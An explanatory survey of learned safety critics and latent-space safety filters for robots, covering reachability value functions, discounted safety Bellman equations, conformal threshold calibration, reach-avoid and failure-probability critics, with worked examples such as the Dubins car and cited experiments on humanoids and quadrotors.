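# Learned safety critics and latent-space safety filters when dynamics and failures are not given in equations

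## Safety filters and the parts that have to be learned

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets it through if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards, and changes or replaces it if not. The controller, called the task policy, may be a neural network, a conventional program or a person with a joystick. Engineers traditionally compute the filter from equations that describe how the robot moves and which states count as failures. Newer filters learn both from recorded data, often camera images, for tasks where nobody can write the equations down.

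Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets from a table without spilling any. A person can tell from the camera image whether there are sweets on the table. Expressing this as an equation would require the position of every sweet, and the bag hides most of them. Predicting a spill would also require a model of how the soft packaging, loose sweets, gripper and table push against each other.

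Timing also makes the task harder. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag too quickly, the sweets are already sliding out before the first one lands. Slowing down or tilting the bag back no longer helps at that point, so a filter that waited for a visible spill would always act too late.

### Failed states and doomed states

The failure set contains the states that already count as failures, such as sweets on the table or a car touching a wall. The unsafe set contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. It includes the whole failure set and usually many other states.

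A car that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² and has no room to swerve needs 12.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and 1.125 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If it is one metre from a wall and driving towards it, the car is safe at the lower speed but will crash at the higher one, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the same effect for a car on a race track, where the region of safe positions shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed rises. The unsafe set therefore depends on what the machine can do as well as on where it is, so better brakes would shrink the unsafe set without changing the failure set.

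Finding some safe states is easy. A robot that never moves never collides with a stationary obstacle, although customers may not want it, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter*. It is more useful to know the largest safe set, which is everything outside the unsafe set, because a filter built on the exact boundary of that set does not have to intervene anywhere inside it.

### From a margin to a filter rule

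The construction starts from a margin function ℓ, which gives each state s a number that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For collision avoidance, the margin is commonly the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign when the robot is inside the obstacle. The margin describes only the present moment, so a car one metre from a wall has a margin of +1 however fast it is moving.

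The value function V looks ahead:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ), starting from s_0 = s.

Each policy, run forever from state s, has a lowest margin that the robot reaches along the way. V(s) is the highest value of that lowest margin that any policy can achieve. If V(s) is negative, every policy ends in failure, so the unsafe set is exactly the states with negative V. V is specific to one robot and one definition of failure. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists the dynamics, actuator limits, constraints and assumed disturbances as what must be fixed before V can be computed.

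Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), V(f(s, a)) } is the worst margin if the robot takes a now and then behaves as safely as it can. A learned estimate of V or Q is a safety critic. The safest policy chooses, in every state, the action that leads to the highest V, and it serves as the filter's fallback policy. The filter rule is then short:

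- if V(f(s, a)) > ε for the proposed action a, execute a;
- otherwise execute the action of the fallback policy.

In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues note that practitioners often set it somewhat higher to allow for numerical errors and delays in the system.

This is a least-restrictive filter, since it leaves the task policy alone until the last moment at which intervention still works. Induction shows that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe. From a safe state, an action that passes the check leads to another safe state. If the proposed action fails the check, the fallback policy picks one that leads to a safe state. Such an action must exist, because otherwise the current state would already be unsafe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Hsu and colleagues conclude that, with this perfect filter, a designer can optimise the task policy without regard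 to safety and let the filter enforce the constraint. Every step of the safety argument uses the true V and the true f.

### The Dubins car

Researchers check these ideas on a small benchmark, the Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and controls only how fast it turns. Its state consists of its position (p_x, p_y) and its heading θ. In Nakamura and colleagues' version, the car moves at 1 m/s and chooses every 0.05 s between driving straight on, turning left at 1.25 rad/s (about 72 degrees per second) and turning right at the same rate. It must stay out of a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m centred at the origin. The margin function ℓ(s) = p_x² + p_y² − 0.25 is negative inside the obstacle and positive outside it, although its value is not the distance to the obstacle's edge.

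Geometry gives part of the exact answer. At these speeds the tightest turn follows a circle of radius 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. Suppose the car is at distance d from the obstacle's centre, heads straight for it, and turns as hard as it can. The centre of its turning circle is 0.8 m to its side, which is √(d² + 0.8²) from the obstacle's centre. The car gets past only if that distance is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m, so d must be at least 1.025 m. A car heading straight for the obstacle therefore can't avoid a collision once it is within about 52 cm of the obstacle's edge.

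At d = 1 m the margin is +0.75, but V is about −0.02 because even the hardest turn clips the obstacle. A car driving past the obstacle only 0.6 m from its centre is safe because it can turn away. Seen from above, the failure set is the same disc for every heading, while the unsafe set is that disc plus a bulge on the side from which the car approaches.

A head-on car at 1.07 m can still escape. One more step straight ahead would bring it to 1.02 m with the same heading, where V is negative, so the filter blocks that step and turns the car hard.

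The car has only three state variables, so a computer can find V on a grid for every position and heading. Researchers use such a simple car because they can then compare a learned filter with the right answer point by point, which nobody can do for the bag of sweets.

### What the classical theory takes as given

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing the unsafe set, the safest policy and V. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, and treats the second as an opponent trying to break the separation. If the pair starts outside the unsafe set and the first aircraft follows the optimal control, the method guarantees that the second cannot force a violation. Wind and modelling error can be handled the same way, as long as they stay within stated bounds.

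The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The filter knows the true state at every step. Hsu and colleagues adopt this for most of their review and call it a simplification in every case, though an acceptable one in many settings.
2. The dynamics f are available, either as equations or as a trustworthy simulator.
3. Somebody has specified the failure set, normally through a margin function written by hand.
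4. A solver has found V exactly, or so nearly that the difference does not matter.

The last of these takes a lot of computation even when the other three hold. A standard solver stores V at the nodes of a grid, and the result approaches the true V as the grid becomes finer. For their race car, which has five state variables, Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, or about 159 million. Each additional variable multiplies the number of nodes again, and they put the practical limit on ordinary hardware at about six variables.

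A latent safety filter gives up all four and puts a learned component in the place of each.

| Classical assumption | Learned replacement | What an error in it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Known state s | Encoder that turns observations into a latent state z | Give a safe and an unsafe situation the same z |
| Known dynamics f | Latent dynamics that predict the next z for each action | Train the critic on futures that would never happen |
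| Known failure set | Classifier ℓ(z) fitted to observations with failure labels | Guard against the wrong events, or miss real ones |
| Exactly solved V and safest policy | Safety critic and fallback policy from reinforcement learning | Intervene too late or too often, or with an action that does not help |

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a classifier supplies ℓ and reinforcement learning inside the world model produces the critic and the safety policy together. The guarantee no longer holds, because the induction argument above does not apply when V and f are estimates.

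### What a world model does

The encoder and the latent dynamics together make up the world model. The encoder is a neural network that condenses what the robot observes into a list of numbers, the latent state z. One colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers; in the simulated tasks of Nakamura and colleagues the latent state has 544. The latent dynamics are a second network, which takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. The two run in alternation:

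- predict: from z_t and the action a_t, compute a guess ẑ_{t+1} of the next latent state;
- correct: when the next observation arrives, the encoder combines it with ẑ_{t+1} into z_{t+1}.

Carrying the latent state estimate forward matters because a single image omits information, such as how fast the bag is rising. A latent state that also draws on earlier images can hold that information. World models predict either a single next state or a probability distribution over next states.

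Both networks learn from recorded observations and actions, without needing the true state. One common scheme trains the latent state so that another network can reconstruct the camera image from it. Another trains the dynamics to predict the encoding of the next recorded image.

Once trained, the model can skip the correction step and feed its own predictions back in. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states predicted without moving the robot. The main benefit for a safety critic is that it can train on imagined failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, instead of real ones. Exact computation is still infeasible, because a grid over 544 latent variables with just two nodes per variable would have more than 10^163 nodes. The critic therefore has to be learned even if the world model is perfect.

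The filter is limited by the model it relies on. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that the filter can distinguish only situations that the encoder represents differently. The model's predictions also drift from what happens. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) writes the next latent state as the prediction plus an error, and uses held-out recordings to find a region that contains the error with a chosen probability.

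### Conformal calibration

That last step uses conformal calibration, which several latent filters use to set their thresholds. Zero is the natural threshold when V is exact, but a learned critic will assign positive values to some unsafe actions, so zero is no longer a reliable cutoff. Conformal calibration instead chooses the threshold using examples held out from training.

A filter can score each proposed action, with high scores for dangerous ones, and refuse every action whose score reaches a threshold τ. To set τ, the designer collects n unsafe actions, computes their scores, and picks a tolerable miss rate δ, which is the probability that the filter accepts a new unsafe action. In Mootz and colleagues' version, τ is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 scores and δ = 0.05, k = 0.05 × 100 = 5, so τ is the 5th smallest score.

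This works because, if nothing distinguishes a new unsafe action from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The filter misses the action only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5 in 100. The same bound holds for a poor score, but a filter that uses one typically refuses many more safe actions.

For a safety critic, where positive means safe, the order is reversed. The threshold is the 5th largest of the 99 critic values, and the filter accepts only actions with values above it.

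The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This holds if all 100 actions are independent draws from one distribution and the designer fixed the score before looking at the calibration examples. The condition is easy to violate in robotics. Ninety-nine unsafe actions from consecutive frames of one recording are nearly identical, and scores from one kind of bag are little help in predicting scores for a stiffer one.

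Even under exchangeability, the 5% is an average over both calibration sets and new actions. For independent draws without ties, the true miss rate of a single calibrated filter varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set may well produce a filter that misses 8%. The bound also applies to only one unsafe proposal at a time. If misses were independent, a filter that faced ten unsafe proposals would let at least one through about 40% of the time.

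Calibrating for a small miss rate takes many unsafe examples. The rule requires n ≥ 1/δ − 1, which is 19 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%. With exactly that minimum, k is 1 and the threshold is the score of the unsafe example that looks safest, so one wrong label can determine the threshold.

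## The safety Bellman equation and what discounting does to it

Training a safety critic requires a target that a computer can calculate from one recorded step. The definition of V doesn't supply one, since it refers to every policy and to the whole future. The way around this is to split off the present moment. The margin now is ℓ(s) whatever the robot does next, and the lowest margin from the next step onwards is, under the best policy, the V of the next state. This gives

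V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }, with s′ = f(s, a).

An equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it is a Bellman equation, and this one is the safety Bellman equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward r, uses a different one:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ].

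The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. More importantly, rewards add up, so many good steps can outweigh a bad one. Suppose a robot can take a wide route that keeps its margin at +1 for 99 steps but hits a shelf for one step at −1, or a narrow route with a margin of +0.5 for all 100 steps. If the margin is the reward and γ is close to 1, the wide route totals about 98 and the narrow one about 50, so the robot learns to hit the shelf. If the score is instead the minimum margin, the wide route gets −1 and the narrow one +0.5. A heavy collision penalty would also reverse the ranking, but someone would have to choose its size, and zero would no longer separate safe states from states where failure is unavoidable.

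### Why repeated updates can get stuck

Reinforcement learning solves its Bellman equation by repetition. It starts from a guess for V, computes the right-hand side at every state, and uses the result as the next guess. With ordinary rewards and γ below 1, this always works because the update is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses across all states by at least a fixed factor.

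Without discounting, the safety update is not a contraction, so it may not shrink the gap between two value estimates. Suppose a robot is parked one metre from a wall and stays there. Its margin is always +1, so the equation reads V = min{1, V}. The right answer is 1, but any smaller number also satisfies the equation. A critic that starts at −3 stays there after every update, and the filter wrongly classifies the robot as unable to avoid the wall. Two critics that start at −3 and −4 also stay 1 apart, however many times they are updated.

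An exact computation avoids this problem if its initial guess is above every margin. But a learned critic makes errors throughout training, and nothing in this update raises a value that becomes too low by mistake.

### The discounted equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the equation so that reinforcement learning could solve it:

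V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

For the parked robot, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V}, whose only solution is 1. With γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of −3, the next two guesses are −2.6 and −2.24, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

The proof that this holds for any system starts with two guesses, V₁ and V₂, that differ by at most D at every state.

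1. The best next values, max over a of V₁(s′) and max over a of V₂(s′), also differ by at most D.
2. Taking the minimum of each with the same ℓ(s) cannot increase the difference.
3. The term (1 − γ) ℓ(s) is the same for both guesses and cancels. The factor γ multiplies what is left, so the new guesses differ by at most γD.

The Banach fixed-point theorem then implies that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The argument also covers a worst-case disturbance d, such as wind. This adds a minimum over d, but the proof still works for the same reason as in step 2. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version, which chooses the best action under the worst d.

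*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) explains γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, which happens with probability 1 − γ, only the present margin counts; otherwise the future counts as well.

Fisac and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that learns from recorded steps without a model of the dynamics, and checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as grids can handle. Among the 14 methods listed in the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), theirs is the earliest that needs no dynamics model.

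### How a doomed state gets a positive value

The discounted equation has one solution, but that solution is not the original V. Consider a robot with a margin of +1 that will certainly fail in n steps, with a margin of −1 at that point. The true V is −1 for every n. The discounted value is −1 at the failure itself. One step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, two steps earlier it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ², and in general

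V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

With probability γⁿ, the episode lasts long enough to reach the failure; otherwise it ends before the failure occurs. Once γⁿ drops below one half, the value is positive, and a filter with its threshold at zero classifies the robot as safe even though failure is unavoidable.

| γ | Doomed state passes threshold 0 from | Doomed state passes threshold 0.4 from | Updates that guarantee a tenfold smaller error |
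|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 12 steps | 22 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 120 steps | 230 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 1,204 steps | 2,302 |

At 20 decisions per second, 69 steps last about three and a half seconds and 7 steps last about a third of a second. Whether that is enough depends on how much time passes between the last chance to prevent a failure and the failure itself.

These figures also depend on the scale of the margin. If the robot has a margin of +3 before the same failure, the value with γ = 0.99 is positive when failure is at least 29 steps away, instead of at least 69. The scale does not affect the sign of the undiscounted V, which depends only on whether the margin ever goes negative.

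For pure avoidance, discounting errs on the optimistic side in every system. The present margin ℓ(s) is never lower than min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }, so mixing some of it in never lowers the result. One discounted update applied to the true V therefore gives a value at least as high as V at every state. Further updates preserve this order, so the discounted solution is also at least as high as V everywhere. A filter that used this solution without any other error would never intervene needlessly, but it could miss states from which failure is unavoidable. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that discounting errs on the pessimistic side in reach-avoid problems.

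For the Dubins car, the error can matter even over short times. In the head-on case at 1 m, where V is about −0.02, the margin during the hard turn falls gradually from 0.75 to its minimum over 14 steps. With γ = 0.99, the margins before the minimum carry 13% of the weight, which lifts the discounted value to at least +0.02. States like this lie at the edge of the unsafe set, where a least-restrictive filter is meant to intervene.

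### Thresholds, annealing and other ways to discount

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold above zero. At γ = 0.99, raising it from 0 to 0.4 extends the warning from 68 steps to 119. But the discounted value never exceeds the present margin, so the filter also rejects every state with a margin of 0.4 or less. If the margin is the distance in metres, a robot could no longer park 40 cm or less from a wall.

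Another remedy is to anneal γ, starting with a low value and raising it towards 1 during training. The discounted solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1, so training converges quickly at first and becomes more accurate later. But raising γ also weakens the contraction, as the last column of the table shows. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coupling between training stability and accuracy, since γ controls both. In practice γ may also stop short of 1, as in the annealed version used for comparison in that paper, where it rose from 0.9 to 0.99.

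*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that Fisac and colleagues inserted the discount ad hoc instead of deriving it from the safety problem. Other formulas also give a contraction, and some give the value the correct sign. One simple example multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ, which gives V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }. An unavoidable failure n steps ahead then has the value −γⁿ, which is negative for every n.

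Several papers take similar approaches. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues) had already obtained a unique solution by using the minimum of a discounted reward. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) constructs a discounted value for pure avoidance whose Bellman operator is a contraction and whose sign still identifies the unsafe set exactly. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) has the same aim and interprets reinforcement learning algorithms as sample-based approximations of its operator.

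Getting the sign right in theory may not help a neural network much, though. In the simple example, a failure 500 steps ahead has a value of about −0.007 at γ = 0.99, while every state that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 0. An approximation error of 0.01 is enough to confuse the two. Fisac's version gets the sign of distant failures wrong but gives a safely parked robot its full margin of +1.

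### Training a critic and a fallback policy

With more than a handful of state variables, a neural network has to stand in for the table of values. If the robot has a short list of possible actions, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, the action a, the margin ℓ(s) and the next state s′.
2. Find the action a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′) according to the current critic.
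3. Compute the target y = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), Q̃(s′, a′) }, where Q̃ is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly.
4. Adjust the critic so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y, then move the target network a little towards the critic.

The critic's training targets depend partly on its own estimates, so they are computed with a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Without this copy, each update to the critic would immediately shift the targets for the next update.

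Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, so a program can't try every action to find the best one. Instead, a second network, the actor, learns to output a good action directly. Training adjusts this network to raise Q(s, a), and the trained actor serves as the fallback policy. Only the formula for y differs from standard reinforcement learning, so existing software needs few changes.

The contraction proof assumes an exact update at every state, so it does not apply to this procedure. Training a network on a batch of examples also changes its output at states outside the batch, where it may become less accurate. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore treat their deep networks as untrusted oracles, and a separate supervisor has to check the networks' proposals while the robot runs.

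*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety critic to emergency driving on slippery roads. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, and mirroring and shifting the recordings helped bring the data to about 4.4 million steps. The margin combined the distance to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car was to skidding. Jiang and colleagues trained the critic on these data with γ fixed at 0.99, then used it as a cost while training a steering policy in simulation. They never used the critic to check actions on the road, so the study tests its value for training a policy, not as a safety filter.

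In simulation, the policy avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs. A policy trained with the present margin instead of the critic also avoided every collision, but completed only seven of the ten manoeuvres. Jiang and colleagues then drove a real car at about 15 m/s on a low-grip surface with its electronic stability control switched off. The peak yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis, was 15.5 degrees per second with the learned policy and 32.1 with a conventional planner and controller. Looking ahead evidently helped the policy recover after the swerve. The results are weak evidence of whether the critic puts the edge of the unsafe set in the right place, because none of the simulated policies collided and the road test provided only one comparison.

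### Longer targets: λ-Reachability

Besides discounting, the target y has another weakness. It depends on the critic's value only one step ahead, so each update carries information about a failure back by one step. If the robot falls 80 steps after a push, many updates pass before the value at the moment of the push reflects the fall, and each update relies on a value that is itself an estimate.

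Chen and colleagues replace the single step with a window of random length n. With positive values meaning safe, their target is

y = min{ ℓ(s_t), ℓ(s_{t+1}), …, ℓ(s_{t+n−1}), b }.

The first n entries are recorded margins, so a failure inside the window affects the target immediately. The last entry, b, is the critic's value for the state at the end of the window with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number so high that it cannot be the minimum. After each step, the window grows by another step with probability λ, which gives an average length of 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0, every window has length one, and the average target equals that of Fisac and colleagues with δ in place of γ.

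The update is a contraction for any δ below 1, with a factor equal to the average of δⁿ. For λ = δ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.5, compared with 0.99 for one-step discounting at γ = 0.99. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value even if δ stays fixed, so improving accuracy no longer makes the update less stable.

Below that limit the solution is still too optimistic, as the paper's proof shows. In the example with a margin of +1 before an inevitable failure at −1, λ = δ = 0.99 gives a positive value at 167 or more steps before failure, compared with 69 or more for one-step discounting. These figures assume unlimited windows, while Chen and colleagues cap them at 200 steps.

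The researchers tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground, walked on slopes and stairs, or dodged balls, while random disturbances pushed it towards failure. For the balance tasks, failure meant the robot's base sank to 20 cm or tilted by more than 45 degrees. On the real robot, they pushed it or threw balls at it and ran the critic on the recordings. The table gives the share of states leading to a failure, or already in one, that each critic rated as safe. The supervised critic learned directly from the outcomes of complete recordings and serves as a reference for what is achievable.

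| Test | One-step discounting | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, slopes and stairs | 59.7% | 45.5% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.5% | 48.0% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 18.8% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

In simulation, the length of the window accounts for nearly all of the gain. With λ = 0, the new method misses 47.4% of these states on flat ground, almost as many as one-step discounting. The short training probably explains part of the gap, however. Each critic received 2,000 updates, and its target network moved only 5% of the way towards it every ten updates. A method that passes failures back one step at a time could hardly carry them far in that many updates, and the test does not show how it would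 do with much longer training.

The comparison on the real robot is harder to interpret because the λ critics in those tests had extra training terms and the one-step critic had none. One of these terms trained them directly to predict whether a recorded state led to failure. Even at λ = 0, the λ critics missed 31.8% on flat ground and 54.0% with thrown balls, well below the one-step figures in the table, so something other than the window must explain that part of the improvement.

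Long windows also lost their advantage on flat ground when tested on the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critic trained with long windows depends on a predictable future, and noisy joint sensors make the future harder to predict. In the ball experiments, where motion capture tracked the balls' smooth flight, λ = 0.99 still did much better than λ = 0.5. The team recommends matching the average window to the usual time between a disturbance and the failure it causes.

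Two training choices make this critic even more optimistic. It starts out rating every state as strongly safe, because falsely low values could otherwise spread backwards through the minimum, much as the parked robot's −3 sustained itself. Chen and colleagues also train two critics and use the higher of their two values in the target, which suppresses false alarms. Optimism is riskier than pessimism for a safety filter, since states unlike any in the data may keep their initial rating.

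The method also evaluates one fixed policy, and its equation has no maximum over actions. A negative value means that the robot will fall if it keeps walking the same way, although a better controller might still prevent the fall. Such a critic could support a filter if the evaluated policy were the fallback policy. A positive value after the proposed action would then mean that the fallback can keep the robot safe from there. Chen and colleagues do not train a fallback policy, but they suggest using their target in actor-critic methods, where the actor would learn to increase the value.

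## Critics for reaching a target safely and for the probability of failure

A fallback policy that only avoids failure must keep avoiding it forever, and no finite test can confirm that it will. A finite test can be enough if the fallback ends in a condition already known to be safe. A car that has braked to a standstill in front of a wall won't hit the wall later, so the test only has to show that the car stops in time. This is a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a target set (here, a standstill) without entering the failure set on the way.

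The target has to be somewhere the robot can stay safely. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that from some states a robot can reach a target but cannot avoid failing later. A filter that accepted such states would only postpone the failure. Some machines cannot stand still. The Dubins car, for example, is always moving, but it can circle. A suitable target for it contains every state in which at least one of its two tightest turning circles clears the obstacle, because the car can then avoid the obstacle by continuing to turn.

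A filter built this way is more restrictive than one that only enforces safety, because it also rejects states from which the robot could stay safe indefinitely but could not reach the target.

### The reach-avoid equation

The equation needs a second margin function g, which is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With positive values meaning success, the reach-avoid Bellman equation is

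V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

The inner maximum takes the larger of the value for being in the target now and the value for getting there later. The outer minimum makes V negative if the present state is a failure. V is therefore positive where some policy reaches the target without failing first.

Like the equation for pure avoidance, this one does not give a contraction. Hsu and colleagues again read γ as the probability that the episode continues, which leads to

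V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

If the episode ends now, the robot succeeds only if it is already in the target. Suppose a robot is certain to arrive in n steps, with a failure margin of +1 throughout and a target margin of −1 until it arrives, when it becomes +1. The true V is +1 for every n. The discounted value is 1 in the target, 2γ − 1 one step earlier, and in general

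V = 2γⁿ − 1.

This is the earlier result for an unavoidable failure, 1 − 2γⁿ, with its sign reversed. At γ = 0.99, the value is negative when the robot is 69 or more steps from the target, so the filter classifies it as unsafe even if nothing is in its way. For example, a car that brakes at 1 m/s² from 5 m/s needs five seconds to stop, or 100 steps at 20 decisions per second. With these margins, its value is about −0.27, even in an empty car park. Hsu and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 in one of their experiments, which raises the limit to about 6,900 steps.

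In every reach-avoid problem, discounting can only lower the value, because the first term, min{ ℓ(s), g(s) }, is never higher than the second. The exact discounted solution may therefore reject states from which the target can be reached safely, but it never accepts a state from which no policy can do so. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states labeled successful grows as γ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

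### What a trained network does with it

That guarantee holds only for the exact solution, and Hsu and colleagues' 2021 experiments show that little of it remains when a neural network approximates that solution. They trained critics with double deep Q-learning, a standard method for problems with a small set of actions, and then ran each learned policy in simulation to check the critic's predictions. A false success is a state from which the critic predicted that the policy would reach the target safely, but the policy failed.

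| Simulated task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander, six state variables | 20% | 4% |
| Two cars, one chasing the other | 23.3% | 6.7% |

False successes were the more common error in all four tasks, although the theory allows only errors on the cautious side. Some of them may come from weak policies rather than bad predictions, because the test compares the critic with what the learned policy achieved, not with what the best possible policy could achieve. However, a filter has only the learned policy to fall back on, so this distinction matters little for filtering.

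The filter can simulate the fallback policy before accepting an action, instead of relying on the critic's value. It accepts the action if the simulated run reaches the target safely. With an exact simulator, the false-success rate is zero by construction, and the false-failure rates for the two Dubins cars were 4.8% and 2.5%. A robot whose dynamics are not given in equations has no exact simulator. It could use a world model instead, but the model's prediction errors could then make the check wrong.

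Even with an exact simulator, success against one simulated opponent doesn't guarantee success against every action the opponent could take. In the chase, the simulation also used a learned policy for the pursuer. Hsu and colleagues repeated it with up to 59,049 fixed action sequences for the pursuer. In 33% of the sampled states from which the other car had got through in the first simulation, at least one of these sequences stopped it.

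### Arrival with a given probability

When motors slip or wind gusts are random, a robot can rarely be certain of arriving. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, derived a value that bounds the probability from below. With the sign reversed and the scale set to run from −1 to 1, their equation is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }.

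Here ℓ is −1 in the failure set and +1 elsewhere, g is +1 in the target and negative elsewhere, and E is the average over random next states under a fixed policy. Wherever V is positive, that policy reaches the target safely with probability at least V.

V never exceeds the true probability of success. If a guess for V satisfies this bound, the updated guess does too. Outside the target and failure sets, this holds because the average guess for the next state cannot exceed the probability of success from the current state, γ shrinks that average if it is positive, and g is negative. In the target, the value and the probability are both 1, and in the failure set the value is −1. Repeated updates converge to V, so V also satisfies the bound.

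The bound gets weaker as the target gets farther away, because a guaranteed arrival in n steps has the value γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and a required success probability of 90%, a guaranteed arrival passes only if it takes at most ten steps. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the bound by the average discount over successful runs, which a separate network learns to predict. They state that the corrected number is no longer a certified bound.

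The corrected number guides the policies, so the experiments test it as a training signal, not as a certificate. In two simulated locomotion tasks with 10% noise on the actions, the policies reached the target in 94% and 80% of runs. With the same amount of training, policies trained with an equation that gives credit only on arrival reached it in 32% and 44% of runs. The denser signal from g seems to account for the difference, since both versions used the correction.

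Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler value to train a fallback policy. In a deterministic system, it is γᴺ if the policy first reaches the target safely after N steps and zero if it never does. The value is positive however long a safe arrival takes, and maximising it favours quick arrivals. But a distant arrival would still be hard to distinguish from none using a learned critic, as distant failures are when γᵗ multiplies the margin. Yun and colleagues check whether a state is safe by simulating the fallback policy with known equations, rather than by using the critic. The simulation runs until the system enters a small region around an equilibrium, where a conventional controller with a proof of safety takes over.

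Yun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and a height limit of 3 m. The trained fallback recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a fallback designed by hand. For the states near the limit, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. All 10,000 test episodes stayed below the limit, even though the path the quadrotor had to follow went above it. When the filter was removed after training, no episode was safe. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the filter and the known dynamics, so it doesn't carry over to a robot whose dynamics are learned.

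### Estimating the probability of failure

All of these targets except the last require someone to supply at least one graded margin. The other common type of critic needs only a yes-or-no label, such as whether the robot has fallen over. Let c be 1 if the present state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic then satisfies

Q_fail(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_fail(s′, a′)],

where the policy under evaluation chooses a′. High values mean danger here, so a filter accepts an action if ε − Q_fail is positive, where ε is the tolerated risk.

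*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced this critic in a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The robot first practises an easier task in which failures are acceptable, then learns a harder one with the critic as a filter. At each step, the filter samples several actions from the task policy and discards the risky ones. If none passes, it takes the least risky action, so there is no separate fallback policy.

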